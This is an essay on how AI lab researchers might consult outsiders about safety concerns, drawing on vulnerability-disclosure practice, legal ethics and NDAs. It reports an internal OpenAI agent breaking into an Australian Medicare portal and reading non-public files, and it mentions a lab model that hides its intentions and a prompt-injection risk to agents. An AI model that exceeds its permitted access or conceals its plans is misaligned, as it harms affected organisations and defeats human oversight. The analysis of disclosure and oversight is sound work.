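Suppose an engineer tells the safety team about a new training technique and a month later hears someone from another company describe it at a party. The engineer will probably tell the safety team less next time, and managers may limit who can see what. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call such limits compartmentalisation and treat them as the main defence for know-how. At level 2 they are an informal habit, and by level 4 encryption separates one group's work from another's. The experts disagreed sharply about whether the gain in security justified the loss of productivity and collaboration. These limits would hurt safety researchers early on, because finding out why a model behaves strangely usually means asking several teams what they changed.

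This premise is plausible, but it applies mainly to secrets shared without their owner's knowledge. An engineer who knows in advance that a memo will go to one named scientist, and who can ask for a line to be removed, has much less reason to stop talking. Compartmentalisation also makes outside help more necessary, because fewer insiders can see the whole problem. And the level 2 rules include whistleblower reporting and protection, so even a framework for keeping secrets provides a way for people to raise an alarm when they need to.

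### What can outsiders add?

The first argument for outside scrutiny is that insiders can misjudge their own work. People who built a safety test together tend to share assumptions about what it measures. They may also own shares in the lab, have promised a release date or like the colleagues whose work they are checking. A tired but honest team can believe that an odd result is noise.

RAND's work on know-how gives an example of how background shapes judgement. Some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that costly physical measures, such as soundproofing and shielding against stray electronic signals, were necessary or worth the money. Most experts from intelligence considered them essential against state attackers. A security team hired from only one of these groups might never have debated whether the measures were needed.

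Some expertise exists only outside a lab. A lab can hire a former intelligence officer, but it cannot easily hire someone who knows how a competitor's model behaved in a test that the lab has also run. The RAND framework, which gives labs a common way to describe their defences, depended on experts from many organisations. Of the 32 experts whom RAND interviewed for the 2024 report, 14 worked at leading AI companies, and others came from government and the security industry.

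The public would bear much of the harm if a dangerous model escaped or malicious people got hold of it. RAND accepts that companies rightly design their own security and cannot responsibly reveal everything about it. But it warns that one security team's idiosyncratic view could have "implications far wider than for the organization itself".

Outside experts lack context, and may spend a week on an explanation that an insider could have ruled out in a minute. Supplying the context takes time and usually means revealing more confidential information. Outsiders may also have their own interests. An academic may want a publication, an assessor may want the lab's next contract, and a campaigner may want the project to stop. A researcher can reduce these problems by asking a narrow question and finding out about the expert's interests first.

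The public's stake in the outcome is a better argument for involving regulators and courts than for consulting outside scientists privately, because a scientist whom a researcher trusts is no more accountable to the public than the lab is. Even so, the public's stake weakens any lab's claim that confidential information is purely its own business.

Outsiders may miss the same things as insiders because the field is small and its members read the same papers, use similar tests and move between labs and assessors. A second opinion from a former teammate may add little beyond reassurance. Someone who uses different methods is usually a better choice, even if they need more explanation.

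### The unilateralist's curse

Many employees may hold the same secret, and any one of them can reveal it. Philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky, but the most optimistic member of the group disagrees and mentions it at a conference, in effect deciding for everyone. The details soon become widely known.

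The mathematics is simple. Suppose that disclosing a secret would be wrong, that *n* people can each disclose it, and that each of them mistakenly judges disclosure to be right with probability *p*. The secret is safe only if all of them judge correctly, which has a probability of (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of a wrongful disclosure is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Even if people are careful and each has only a 5% chance (*p*) of wrongly sharing a secret, the chance that at least one of them shares it is 23% for five people and 64% for 20.

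The formula assumes that people's errors are independent, but colleagues talk to each other and read the same documents. If all 20 always reached the same judgement, the chance would stay at 5%. Real groups usually fall in between.

Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position give weight to what the rest of the group thinks, for example by discussing the decision or accepting the majority's view. An employee who knows that 19 colleagues have the same information and have kept quiet should wonder whether they have noticed something the employee missed. But their silence is weak evidence if they fear losing their jobs. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 say their former colleagues do fear this.

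The curse is also much less serious for consultation than for publication, because a memo to one scientist makes a secret public only if the scientist passes it on or loses control of it. An employee who wrongly decides to consult someone usually does no lasting harm.

### When too many people have to agree

A lab can guard against one person's mistaken decision to disclose information by requiring several people to approve each disclosure. But each approver can also wrongly refuse a justified request. Suppose a request needs approval from a manager, a lawyer, a security officer and an executive, and each wrongly refuses 20% of justified requests. If their errors are independent, 41% of justified requests (0.8^4) pass all four approvers and 59% are refused. If all four always objected to the same requests, only 20% would be refused. A lab whose approvers think alike therefore loses fewer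 good requests, but it also gets less protection from having four of them.

Requiring more approvers blocks more bad requests. Suppose each approver independently accepts 20% of bad requests and rejects 20% of justified ones. Two approvers would let through 4% of bad requests and block 36% of justified ones, while four would let through only about one in 600 bad requests. The best number depends on what the requests contain. Requiring four approvers makes sense for sharing weights, where one mistake could be disastrous. For questions about test results, it would block most useful consultations to prevent a few minor leaks.

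Managers are likely to notice a bad disclosure, which can end up in the newspapers, but not a failure to consult an outside expert who would have found a flaw. A lab that changes its rules only after leaks will therefore keep requiring more approvals.

### An illustration: a possible leak against a missed flaw

A lab could compare the two risks directly. The following example uses invented numbers.

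Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a serious flaw, and insiders have a 40% chance of catching the flaw if it exists. An outside expert has the same chance of catching it, independent of whether the insiders do, so together they have a 64% chance (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). Consulting the expert therefore reduces the chance of a missed flaw from 6% (10% × 60%) to 3.6% (10% × 36%), a drop of 2.4 percentage points.

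Suppose also that the consultation has a 2% chance of causing a leak. Sharing reduces expected harm if 2% of the leak's harm is less than 2.4% of the harm from a missed flaw, so the leak must do less than 1.2 times as much harm as the flaw. The table shows how that limit changes with the circumstances. The limit in every row is for a leak of the full, unredacted material.

| Situation | Reduction in the chance of a missed flaw | Sharing pays if a full leak would do less than |
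|---|---|---|
| Independent expert sees everything | 2.4 points | 1.2 times the harm of a missed flaw |
| Expert catches only 10% of the flaws that insiders miss | 0.6 points | 0.3 times |
| Redaction removes three quarters of a leak's harm; expert catches 30% of what insiders miss | 1.8 points | 3.6 times |
| The same redaction removes what the expert needed; expert catches 5% | 0.3 points | 0.6 times |
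| Lab adds a second independent expert after the first | 1.4 more points | about 0.7 times |

Even a distinguished outside expert who nearly always misses what the insiders miss is worth only a quarter as much as one whose errors are independent of theirs. Redaction can triple the acceptable harm, but only if it leaves in the facts that the expert needs. A second expert adds less value than the first because fewer flaws remain to be found, but adds about the same risk of a leak.

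The calculation leaves out the expert's fee, any delay to the release and the possibility that the lab ignores the advice, and its inputs are hard to estimate. It still separates some cases clearly. If the test result on the cheating model leaked, the lab would be embarrassed and a rival might learn a little, but releasing a model that hides its intentions would be far more harmful. Sharing that result would be worthwhile even if the expert's errors overlapped a good deal with the insiders'. A leak of the model's weights could give a thief the same flawed model with its safeguards removed, so the limit of 1.2 would probably rule out sharing them.

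### What outsiders made of OpenAI's pretraining data

In November 2026 OpenAI published information about pretraining that would ordinarily have stayed secret. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and a model's pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that developers use this loss to compare their models and set shared safety standards. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, included the company's own record on this measure since GPT-3.5. He acknowledged that it would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but considered shared safety measures more urgent.

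Two days later METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis of the record, which covered 13 models tested on text from OpenAI's own code. The paper fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out a model that OpenAI used only internally. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. METR could calculate this without the models' weights, training recipes or other details of how OpenAI had built them.

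Other outsiders soon questioned what the figures meant. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argued that METR had left out a simpler explanation. In gw's view, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once, so the drop may partly reflect catching up. gw treated this as the default explanation, without claiming it was certain. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi (2026), reported in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubted this but noted that OpenAI's test set was small.

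The publication also led to work on Pachocki's proposal itself. One objection to limiting loss is that developers can improve a model after pretraining. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested this on models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same pretraining performance, capability scores rose about half as fast as among the best open-weight models overall. If the same holds for the leading labs, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

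On 4 December Anthropic published its own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, described this as responding in kind and noted that labs rarely share such data. OpenAI had given its competitors information and within two weeks received some from one of them. It could accept the risk of sharing partly because a chart of losses shows how well the models predict text but not how to build them. Outsiders would probably need to know what OpenAI changed in training to settle whether the drop in loss was a lasting acceleration or a delayed catch-up, and that information would be much more useful to a rival.

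## Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

Security researchers who find a flaw in software also have to decide whom to tell and when. Most follow a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which they first tell the product's maker privately, then tell the public once there is a fix or a deadline has passed. This gives the maker time to fix the flaw before criminals can learn of it from the publication, whereas keeping it secret from everyone would leave it open for the next person who finds it.

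### From private report to publication

The person who discovers the flaw is the finder, and the company or volunteer project that makes the product is the vendor. Sometimes a coordinator passes information between them and helps settle disputes. The best-known coordinator is CERT/CC, a team at Carnegie Mellon University that wrote a widely used handbook, *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. In *Cybersecurity Information Sharing*, Sridhar, Householder and colleagues analysed records of 434,000 emails that had passed through CERT/CC since 1993, covering about 46,000 vulnerabilities.

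A typical case has five steps:

1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the vendor, explains how to reproduce it and usually gives a date for publication.
2. The vendor acknowledges the report. If nobody answers, the finder can turn to a coordinator.
3. The vendor verifies the flaw by reproducing it, then works out how serious it is and which products contain it.
4. The vendor writes, tests and releases a fix, sometimes with the finder's help.
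5. The finder, the vendor or both publish the details, so that users know why they should update and other researchers can learn from the mistake.

Everyone who knows about the flaw is under an embargo, an agreed period of secrecy, from the first step until publication. The international standard ISO/IEC 29147 covers how the vendor communicates with outsiders, such as by receiving reports and publishing advisories, and a second standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers how it investigates and repairs the flaw internally.

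Finders differ on who else may join an embargo. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, including other companies' products, normally shares its reports only with those who can repair the flaw, even if the flaw puts others at risk. Project Zero (2019) explains in an FAQ that sharing reports with others under embargo has led to more leaks, slower fixes and inconsistent decisions about whom to include.

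### Why finders set deadlines

Only the vendor can release the fix, so a finder who promises to wait for it lets the vendor decide how long the flaw stays secret. Members of Project Zero worked this way for over a decade before the team adopted deadlines. Many fixes took more than six months, and some vendors never fixed the flaw. A deadline limits the vendor's power to delay, because the finder will publish on a known date whether or not the vendor has released a fix.

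Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC by default publishes a vulnerability 45 days after it first tries to contact the vendor, even if no patch exists. A vendor therefore can't delay publication by not responding. CERT/CC may move the date if attackers are already using the flaw or a repair requires changing an industry standard.

Project Zero's *90+30 policy* long gave vendors 90 days to release a patch and users another 30 days to install it before Project Zero published the details. If there was no patch by day 90, the policy called for publishing the details then, or up to 14 days later if the patch was nearly ready. By July 2025, vendors had fixed all but 95 of the 2,131 flaws handled under this policy. Project Zero has extended a deadline beyond its own rules in only ten cases. It also saw one vendor respond 40% faster over seven years, but there is no comparison group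 to show how much that vendor would have improved anyway.

In November 2026 Project Zero announced a new policy. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains that attackers with AI can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so withholding details gives users a false sense of secrecy. AI has also made it more likely that several people will find the same flaw. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year. Silvanovich concludes that vendors must fix flaws faster than the old policy encouraged them to.

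Three days later Anthropic shortened its deadlines for flaws that its Claude models find in other people's software. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives one of the same reasons: if one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), by contrast, does not commit to a publication date, and the company usually waits for the vendor's consent.

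| Finder or coordinator | Default time before publication | Room for extension |
|---|---|---|
| **CERT/CC** | 45 days | Negotiable |
| **Project Zero** (2021 policy) | 90 days, or 30 days after a patch released in time | 14 days if a patch is nearly ready |
| **Anthropic** | 90 days; from January 2027, 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others | 14 days if the vendor is making progress |
| **OpenAI** | No fixed time | OpenAI decides case by case |

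Disclosure deadlines work only if the finder keeps to them and the vendor has the staff to respond. Anthropic admits that it has not yet published some serious flaws whose 90 days have run out, and is giving their maintainers another 30 days. According to its disclosure dashboard, by 2 November it had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of those flaws, though some of the reports were only days old. Even with a firm deadline, a volunteer with a hundred reports to read may be unable to work any faster.

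### Does disclosure speed up fixes?

The best-known evidence comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), which combined data from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that published flaws, to examine how disclosure changed the time vendors took to release patches. Disclosure made a vendor 137% more likely to patch, and instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. The later journal version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, reports that disclosure raises the instantaneous probability of a patch nearly two and a half times. A vendor with a 1% chance of releasing a patch on any given day while the flaw was secret would have a chance of nearly 2.5% once the flaw was public.

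The study is observational, so part of the difference may come from the kinds of flaw that become public. The data are also old, covering 2001 to 2003 according to The Shape of Code (2016), a blog that replotted them. Arora and his co-authors also found that vendors responded faster to flaws that CERT/CC handled, perhaps because the coordinator had better contacts and supplied useful analysis. That suggests a good intermediary, like pressure, can speed up a fix.

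Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* reports that organisations took about ten days longer on average to deal with a flaw when attack code came out first. Among flaws that attackers used, those with published code saw nearly 15 times as much attack activity. Some of this may be because people write code for the flaws that are most worth attacking. The two studies are compatible, since public knowledge of a flaw can put pressure on a vendor even if nobody publishes code to exploit it.

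Under a trial that Willis (2025) announced, Project Zero tells the public within about a week of reporting a flaw that it has done so and when the deadline falls, but withholds the technical details. A lab employee who consults an outside expert in stages does much the same.

### Meltdown and Spectre: an embargo across an industry

The hardest embargoes involve many vendors. In 2017 Project Zero and several other groups independently discovered that most modern processors could leak secrets. Processors save time by predicting which instructions will come next and running them early. They discard the results of wrong predictions, but traces remain in the memory cache, and a malicious program can use those traces to work out data it isn't allowed to access, such as passwords. Researchers named two forms of the attack Meltdown, which mainly affected Intel's chips, and Spectre, which affected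 chips from Intel, AMD and Arm.

Chipmakers, operating-system developers, browser makers and cloud providers, many of them direct competitors, all had to change their products to repair this. Project Zero told the three chip companies on 1 June 2017. Its normal disclosure deadline would have expired at the end of August, but the companies eventually agreed on 9 January 2018.

The embargo failed six days early. Linux developers work in public, so anyone could read their changes, and outsiders wondered why the developers were rushing in a major redesign that slowed computers down. On 26 December an AMD engineer explained on a public mailing list that AMD's chips did not need the change because they did not allow a kind of speculative memory access. Attentive readers could tell from this where to look for the flaw. The technology site The Register reported the flaw on 2 January, and the companies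 published the next day, 216 days after the first confidential report.

Companies outside the embargo, including smaller cloud providers, had to start building their defences after the attack was public. The US government's cybersecurity team also learned of the flaws from the news. Intel later told Congress that it had not informed the government earlier because it had no sign that anyone was exploiting them.

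The case shows that rivals can work on a shared secret for seven months. It also shows that people can reveal a secret unintentionally, as the AMD engineer did when explaining why a patch was unnecessary. A lab researcher who tells a colleague elsewhere that "our model can't have that problem, because we don't train on that" has likewise revealed something about the training.

### Reporting duties in the European Union

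The deadlines so far are voluntary. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has also required manufacturers of digital products sold in the EU to tell the authorities about two kinds of event. One is a vulnerability in their product that a malicious actor is already using. The other is a severe incident affecting the product's security. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page sets out the time limits:

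- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the event
- a fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware
- a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month for a severe incident

For incidents, the month starts at the 72-hour notification, according to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026). ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs the online platform for these reports. The manufacturer files once, and the report goes to ENISA and to a national response team, which passes it to its counterparts in the other countries where the product is available. In exceptional cases, the national team can delay passing it on if wider circulation would itself be a security risk.

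The Act requires companies to share confidential information early, but with a short list of official recipients. It also requires a warning separate from the explanation, so a manufacturer cannot wait to report a problem until it fully understands it.

The duties would cover few of the questions that safety researchers want to ask. A lab that sells an app in the EU might have to report an attack on that app, but a lab would probably not have to report the cheating model from the first section. That model is not on sale, no malicious actor is using a flaw in it, and its strange behaviour has not compromised the security of any product.

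### Extending the practice to AI models

Outsiders who find a problem in an AI model have often had nowhere suitable to report it. Dangerous advice from a model may not count as a security vulnerability in the usual sense, and a researcher who deliberately elicits it may break the lab's terms of use. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes that researchers file standardised flaw reports, that developers accept reports about a wide range of flaws, and that a shared system send each report to every developer whose model may have the same problem.

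The proposal includes safe harbours, which are promises by a company not to sue researchers or close their accounts for good-faith testing. These would help an academic who experiments with a public model. They cover only testing, so they would not release an employee from a confidentiality agreement, which restricts sharing what the employee already knows.

Labs have adopted parts of coordinated disclosure. OpenAI runs a Safety Bug Bounty, which pays for reports of serious risks even if they are not security vulnerabilities. One such risk is that an attacker plants text that makes a user's AI agent give away private data. SecurityWeek reports that the reward can reach $7,500 for a severe problem that the finder can reproduce consistently.

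The labs' terms still give them a lot of control. Anthropic's bounty terms ask finders not to tell anyone that a vulnerability exists until the company gives written permission. Without a time limit, a rule like this lets the vendor delay disclosure indefinitely, which deadlines were meant to prevent. The rule also stops the finder from warning another lab whose model may have the same flaw.

OpenAI keeps vulnerability reports confidential until it has a fix or sufficient mitigation, then agrees on a date for disclosure. It generally does not request a CVE number, which identifies an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, for flaws on its own servers. This makes sense for ordinary software, because users don't have to install the fix themselves. But most people use the leading models through the labs' servers, so a competitor may have no public entry to check its own model against.

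Labs can also tell each other directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Confidentiality agreements can hinder this sharing. Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens* reports that partners who used Anthropic's Mythos model to find software flaws had at first asked for such agreements, and that Anthropic later adapted them so that key findings could spread more widely.

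### When the flaw has no patch

A software patch usually replaces a faulty piece of code, but a model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers, and nobody may know which to change. In 2023 a team that included researchers from Google DeepMind found that ChatGPT could start printing memorised training text if asked to repeat a word forever. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published 90 days later. OpenAI could block that request, but the model still contained the memorised text, and another request might bring it out.

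An embargo is harder to justify when no fix is expected. In software, the finder keeps quiet to give the vendor time to fix the flaw. If an AI lab can only make a flaw harder to trigger, the finder and the lab have to agree on how much harder is enough, and the lab has an interest in a low standard. They could agree on a measurable result, such as a limit on how often the attack works, or on a date by which the lab must either meet that limit or restrict the model's use.

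With an unreleased model, the lab has the better option of not releasing it, so the relevant deadline is the release date. A 90-day process is of little use to the researcher with the cheating model if the lab plans to release it in three weeks.

### When the finder works for the vendor

Coordinated disclosure assumes that the finder is free to publish. Project Zero's researchers have no obligations to the vendor, so they can set a publication date and keep to it. An employee who gave their own lab 90 days to fix a model before going public would be threatening to break a contract. The lab would probably treat this as misconduct, and colleagues would have reason to worry about what the employee might publish next.

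Information also moves in opposite directions in disclosure and consultation. In disclosure, an outside finder reports a vulnerability that the vendor needs to know about. In a consultation, the lab already knows about the problem but not its cause, and the employee wants to share information with an outsider to learn more. Disclosure rules are designed to get a secret to the people who can fix the vulnerability, so they do not cover how a lab should choose an adviser or how much to reveal.

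Some disclosure procedures would still be useful for safety questions. Under OpenAI's outbound policy, a security engineer reviews every flaw report before it leaves the company. If an engineer found the flaw, another engineer reviews the report. A programme manager keeps the records, and only certain staff can read the mailing list. OpenAI already has a procedure, then, for sending sensitive technical information to outsiders. A similar review of safety questions would have produced a record of what Balesni and Aschenbrenner sent and who had agreed to it.

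Under Anthropic's policy, if a maintainer does not respond within 15 days, Anthropic aims to take the report to an outside coordinator. A lab employee cannot go straight to an outside coordinator, but the lab could send an unanswered request for a consultation to someone more senior after a fixed time. CERT/CC recommends asking a neutral third party when finder and vendor disagree about a date. In a lab, someone outside the employee's management chain could fill that role.

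Anthropic's dashboard also offers a way to prove what someone knew without revealing it. For each finding, the company publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the text that nobody can practically turn back into the text. When the details come out, anyone can check that they match the hash. A lab could log the hash of an employee's memo on the day they submit it, so that neither side could change the memo undetected in a later dispute.

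### The Medicare portal breach

The practice fits an AI lab best when the lab's model has harmed another organisation. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. It read both public and non-public files on the portal, as Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*.

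Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The dates below are Australian.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
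| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials have heard | 92 |
| 24 September | News of the breach becomes public | 97 |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told Sam Altman that he was disappointed by the late disclosure, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026). SBS News reported that Albanese said nobody was believed to have accessed personal information "at this stage".

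The delay had two parts. For up to 54 days, OpenAI seems not to have known what its agent had done, and it found out only by going back through billions of test and training runs. Better monitoring might have shortened this period, but a disclosure rule could not have, because a reporting deadline only begins once someone notices the incident. For at least the next 29 days, OpenAI had a record of the incident and Services Australia did not know that its server was open to attack. OpenAI may have needed some of that time to check the facts, but it could have sent a short warning first. The EU's 24-hour limit is a useful comparison, although the Act would not have applied, because it covers manufacturers' own products on the EU market and its reporting duties began the day after OpenAI's email.

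OpenAI also chose a weak channel. It emailed an inbox for public tip-offs, where the message sat for almost 36 hours before a daily check. This is a normal way to report a flaw, but OpenAI's agent had already used the flaw to get in. A company in that position should also phone someone at the agency or the national cybersecurity authority and make sure they understand. OpenAI's policy lets it share information with government response teams but sets no time limit for the first warning.

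Services Australia needed very little information that a lab would consider confidential. The email explained that the agent could run commands on the server without a password, listed the kinds of files the agent had read, and disclosed that it had created a small test file. OpenAI offered a briefing and supporting evidence. The agency could repair its server without knowing anything about the model's weights or training. It might reasonably have asked why the agent broke in and whether another one would. That could lead to questions about training, but OpenAI could have answered those later.

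Suppose a member of OpenAI's security team had seen the record in August and thought the company was waiting too long. Under ordinary disclosure practice, they would have had a strong argument for telling Services Australia at once, and a reason to ask who was responsible for doing so and by what date. That practice would not have permitted them to write to the agency themselves, so the company would still have had to name someone who could send the warning.

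## Asking a peer for advice in confidence

Coordinated disclosure gives little guidance to someone who needs advice rather than a fix. Lawyers and psychologists have faced this problem for much longer. They sometimes want a colleague's opinion on a confidential case, and their professional bodies have written rules for how to ask.

### How lawyers and psychologists ask

Most US states base their rules for lawyers on the American Bar Association's Model Rules. Rule 1.6 forbids lawyers to reveal information about a client's case unless the client gives informed consent, the work itself implies permission, or an exception applies. The American Inns of Court's *Seeking Advice about Compliance with Ethics Rules* explains one exception, Rule 1.6(b)(4), which lets lawyers reveal what they reasonably believe necessary to get legal advice about their own compliance with the rules. A lawyer who wants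 to drop a difficult client can therefore ask an ethics specialist whether the rules allow it without first getting the client's consent. Employees of AI companies who are unsure what their confidentiality agreement forbids have a similar need for advice, and some statutes protect certain disclosures to an attorney.

The exception does not cover getting help with the client's case itself. The ABA's ethics committee addressed that in Formal Opinion 98-411 (1998), on consulting lawyers outside one's own firm. Two law professors, Moss and Bridge (1999), describe the decision in *Can We Talk?*. Lawyers may freely ask a general legal question or describe a case as an anonymous hypothetical. They may disclose more without asking the client if they reasonably believe that the colleague's expertise will help the case. But they need the client's explicit consent to reveal privileged information about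 an identifiable client. They also need it to share facts that might harm or embarrass the client if the colleague could foreseeably connect those facts with the client later.

In the committee's view, the colleague has no duty to keep the secret unless they promised to. The promise can be implicit, for instance if the first lawyer says the conversation is "just between us". The committee advised lawyers to get the colleague to promise to stay silent and not to take a case against the client. It also warned them about advisers with opposing loyalties, such as a lawyer who represents only unions when the client is an employer in a labour dispute. A scientist who consults for a rival lab would pose a similar risk to an AI researcher seeking advice.

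Moss and Bridge think the committee's conclusions have little basis in the rules. They also point out that lawyers often don't know before the conversation which facts the colleague will need, so they can't get consent for each one in advance. The Colorado Bar Association's *Ethical Duties Pertaining to Lawyers Consulting Other Lawyers About a Client’s Matter* (2019) still recommends asking the client first, partly because the client may later deny having given permission or disagree about how far it went. OpenAI and Balesni may have had this kind of disagreement.

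A hypothetical question can still reveal who the client is. According to the American Bar Association's *Confidentiality Obligations of Lawyers Posting to Listservs* (2024), lawyers need consent to post a hypothetical question to an email discussion group if readers could probably infer the client or the situation "then or later".

Under Standard 4.06 of the American Psychological Association's *2002 Ethics Code*, psychologists consulting colleagues may not reveal confidential information that could reasonably identify a client, a research participant or an organisation, unless they have consent or cannot avoid the disclosure. They may reveal only as much as the consultation requires.

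Both professions use much the same method. The person seeking advice first asks in the abstract. If the answer is too general, they add facts, leaving out anything that identifies the client or isn't needed to answer the question. If the colleague needs more than that, the person seeking advice asks the client for consent.

For an AI researcher, the lab is in the client's position, but the comparison is imperfect. Lawyers can sometimes infer permission to disclose information because the client hired them to win the case. The Colorado Bar Association notes that they lose this implied permission if the client has expressly limited what they may reveal, and a lab sets a similar limit when its policy forbids any unauthorised disclosure. The researcher may also be worried about the lab's own conduct, in which case asking the lab for consent could defeat the purpose of seeking advice in confidence.

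### What an NDA contains

A lab that agrees to share the facts will usually want the expert to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* (2026) sets out the security terms that OpenAI attaches to supplier contracts. They are much stricter than necessary for one scientist reading a memo, but they show what a lab cares about. The table compares them with typical NDA terms.

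| Clause | What it usually provides | OpenAI's terms for suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| **What counts as confidential** | Covers material marked confidential, or anything a reasonable person would recognise as secret | The main contract defines it |
| **Permitted purpose** | Limits what the recipient may do with the information | Use only to provide the agreed services |
| **Who may see it** | Limits access to the recipient and named colleagues | The supplier lists its staff 15 days before work starts and needs written approval to involve anyone else |
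| **Duration** | Secrecy for a few years, often longer for trade secrets | The supplier keeps the data for seven years unless the contract sets another period |
| **Exceptions** | Frees information that is public, that the recipient already knew or worked out independently, or that the law requires them to disclose | The supplier may tell others about a security incident only if OpenAI directs it or the law requires it |
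| **Return of material** | The recipient returns or destroys all copies | The supplier makes the data unrecoverable and proves it on request |
| **Remedies** | A court can order the recipient to stop, and to pay for the harm | The supplier repays reasonable costs of dealing with a security incident, up to any agreed limit |

For the researcher with the cheating model, a good purpose clause might read "to advise on why the model's written reasoning changed". The scientist could then analyse the results but not use them in a paper. With a vaguer purpose, such as "safety research", neither of them would know which uses were allowed. The definition should also cover phone calls, because some NDAs protect spoken information only if the lab confirms it in writing afterwards.

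The exceptions matter most to the scientist, who may already suspect that a certain training method hides a model's plans. If the same method appears in the memo, dated notes from before the consultation would help show that the idea didn't come from the lab. OpenAI's default of keeping data for seven years would make little sense here, because although a supplier may need old records for an audit, a memo left on a scientist's laptop after they have given their advice only adds to the risk of a leak.

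### Why the expert's promise is not enough

A contract binds a company only if the person who signed it had authority to do so, or if the company led the other side to believe that the signer had it. Most researchers lack this authority. If a researcher signs an NDA in their own name, the contract is between two individuals, and the lab may be unable to enforce it.

An expert's promise to keep the memo confidential cannot replace the lab's permission, because the researcher breaks their own promise to the lab by sending it. The expert's promise is still worth having because it makes a wider leak less likely and shows that the researcher took care. But it does not fully protect the expert, since trade secret law can also apply to people who accept a secret knowing that the sender had no right to share it.

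Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, was one of the outside testers whom OpenAI asked in late 2022 to look for dangerous behaviour in GPT-4 before its release. He found the model's safeguards very easy to break, and OpenAI's staff would not answer his questions. In the podcast's August 2025 interview *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, he says that he asked friends in AI safety whether he was right to worry, and one suggested going to the board. He told OpenAI that he would do so and spoke to a board member. Soon afterwards, he says, OpenAI removed him from the testing programme on the grounds that he had consulted outsiders without permission.

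He says OpenAI never asked him to sign an NDA when he joined, and it was unclear whether one applied to him. But he knew the company did not want him to talk. He thinks the conversations were good for OpenAI, because without them he might have gone to the press. He later learned that OpenAI had better safeguards than its silence had led him to believe. If that is right, a few answers from staff could have made the outside advice unnecessary.

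### What an NDA cannot do

An NDA lets a lab punish a breach but not reverse it. A court can order a scientist to stop talking and to pay damages, but few scientists could pay what a training method is worth. An NDA is therefore useful mainly for deterring breaches and stating clearly what the expert may do. It offers little protection against a careless expert or a stolen laptop.

NDAs can also stop experts from warning other people. Suppose the scientist concludes that the same change in training would make any lab's models hide their plans, and knows that a second lab is about to try it. Under a strict NDA, the scientist could not tell that lab. Before signing, the scientist could ask for a clause that allows a general warning that doesn't name the first lab, once that lab has had two weeks to object or send the warning itself. If the lab refuses, it is asking the scientist to stay silent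 about dangers to others, and the scientist should know this before reading anything.

Advising several labs can also create conflicts for an expert. OpenAI does not let a supplier's assigned staff do similar work for another AI lab at the same time without its written approval. The rule makes sense for contractors with access to OpenAI's systems, but if every lab demanded the same of informal advisers, each adviser could help only one lab at a time. Even without such a rule, a scientist who has read one lab's memo has to be careful about what they tell the next. If the second lab then adopts a similar fix, the first may suspect a leak. Some experts may therefore prefer not to see training details, which is another reason to start with a question that contains none.

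### Third Opinion

Third Opinion is a free service for AI workers who want an expert's view without revealing secrets or asking their employer. The non-profit project OAISIS launched it in late 2024 and has since renamed itself the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI). AIWI is part of Whistleblower-Netzwerk, a German organisation that supports whistleblowers. In its press release, OAISIS (2024) said that insiders without a safe way to get an outside opinion are left wondering whether their concerns are justified.

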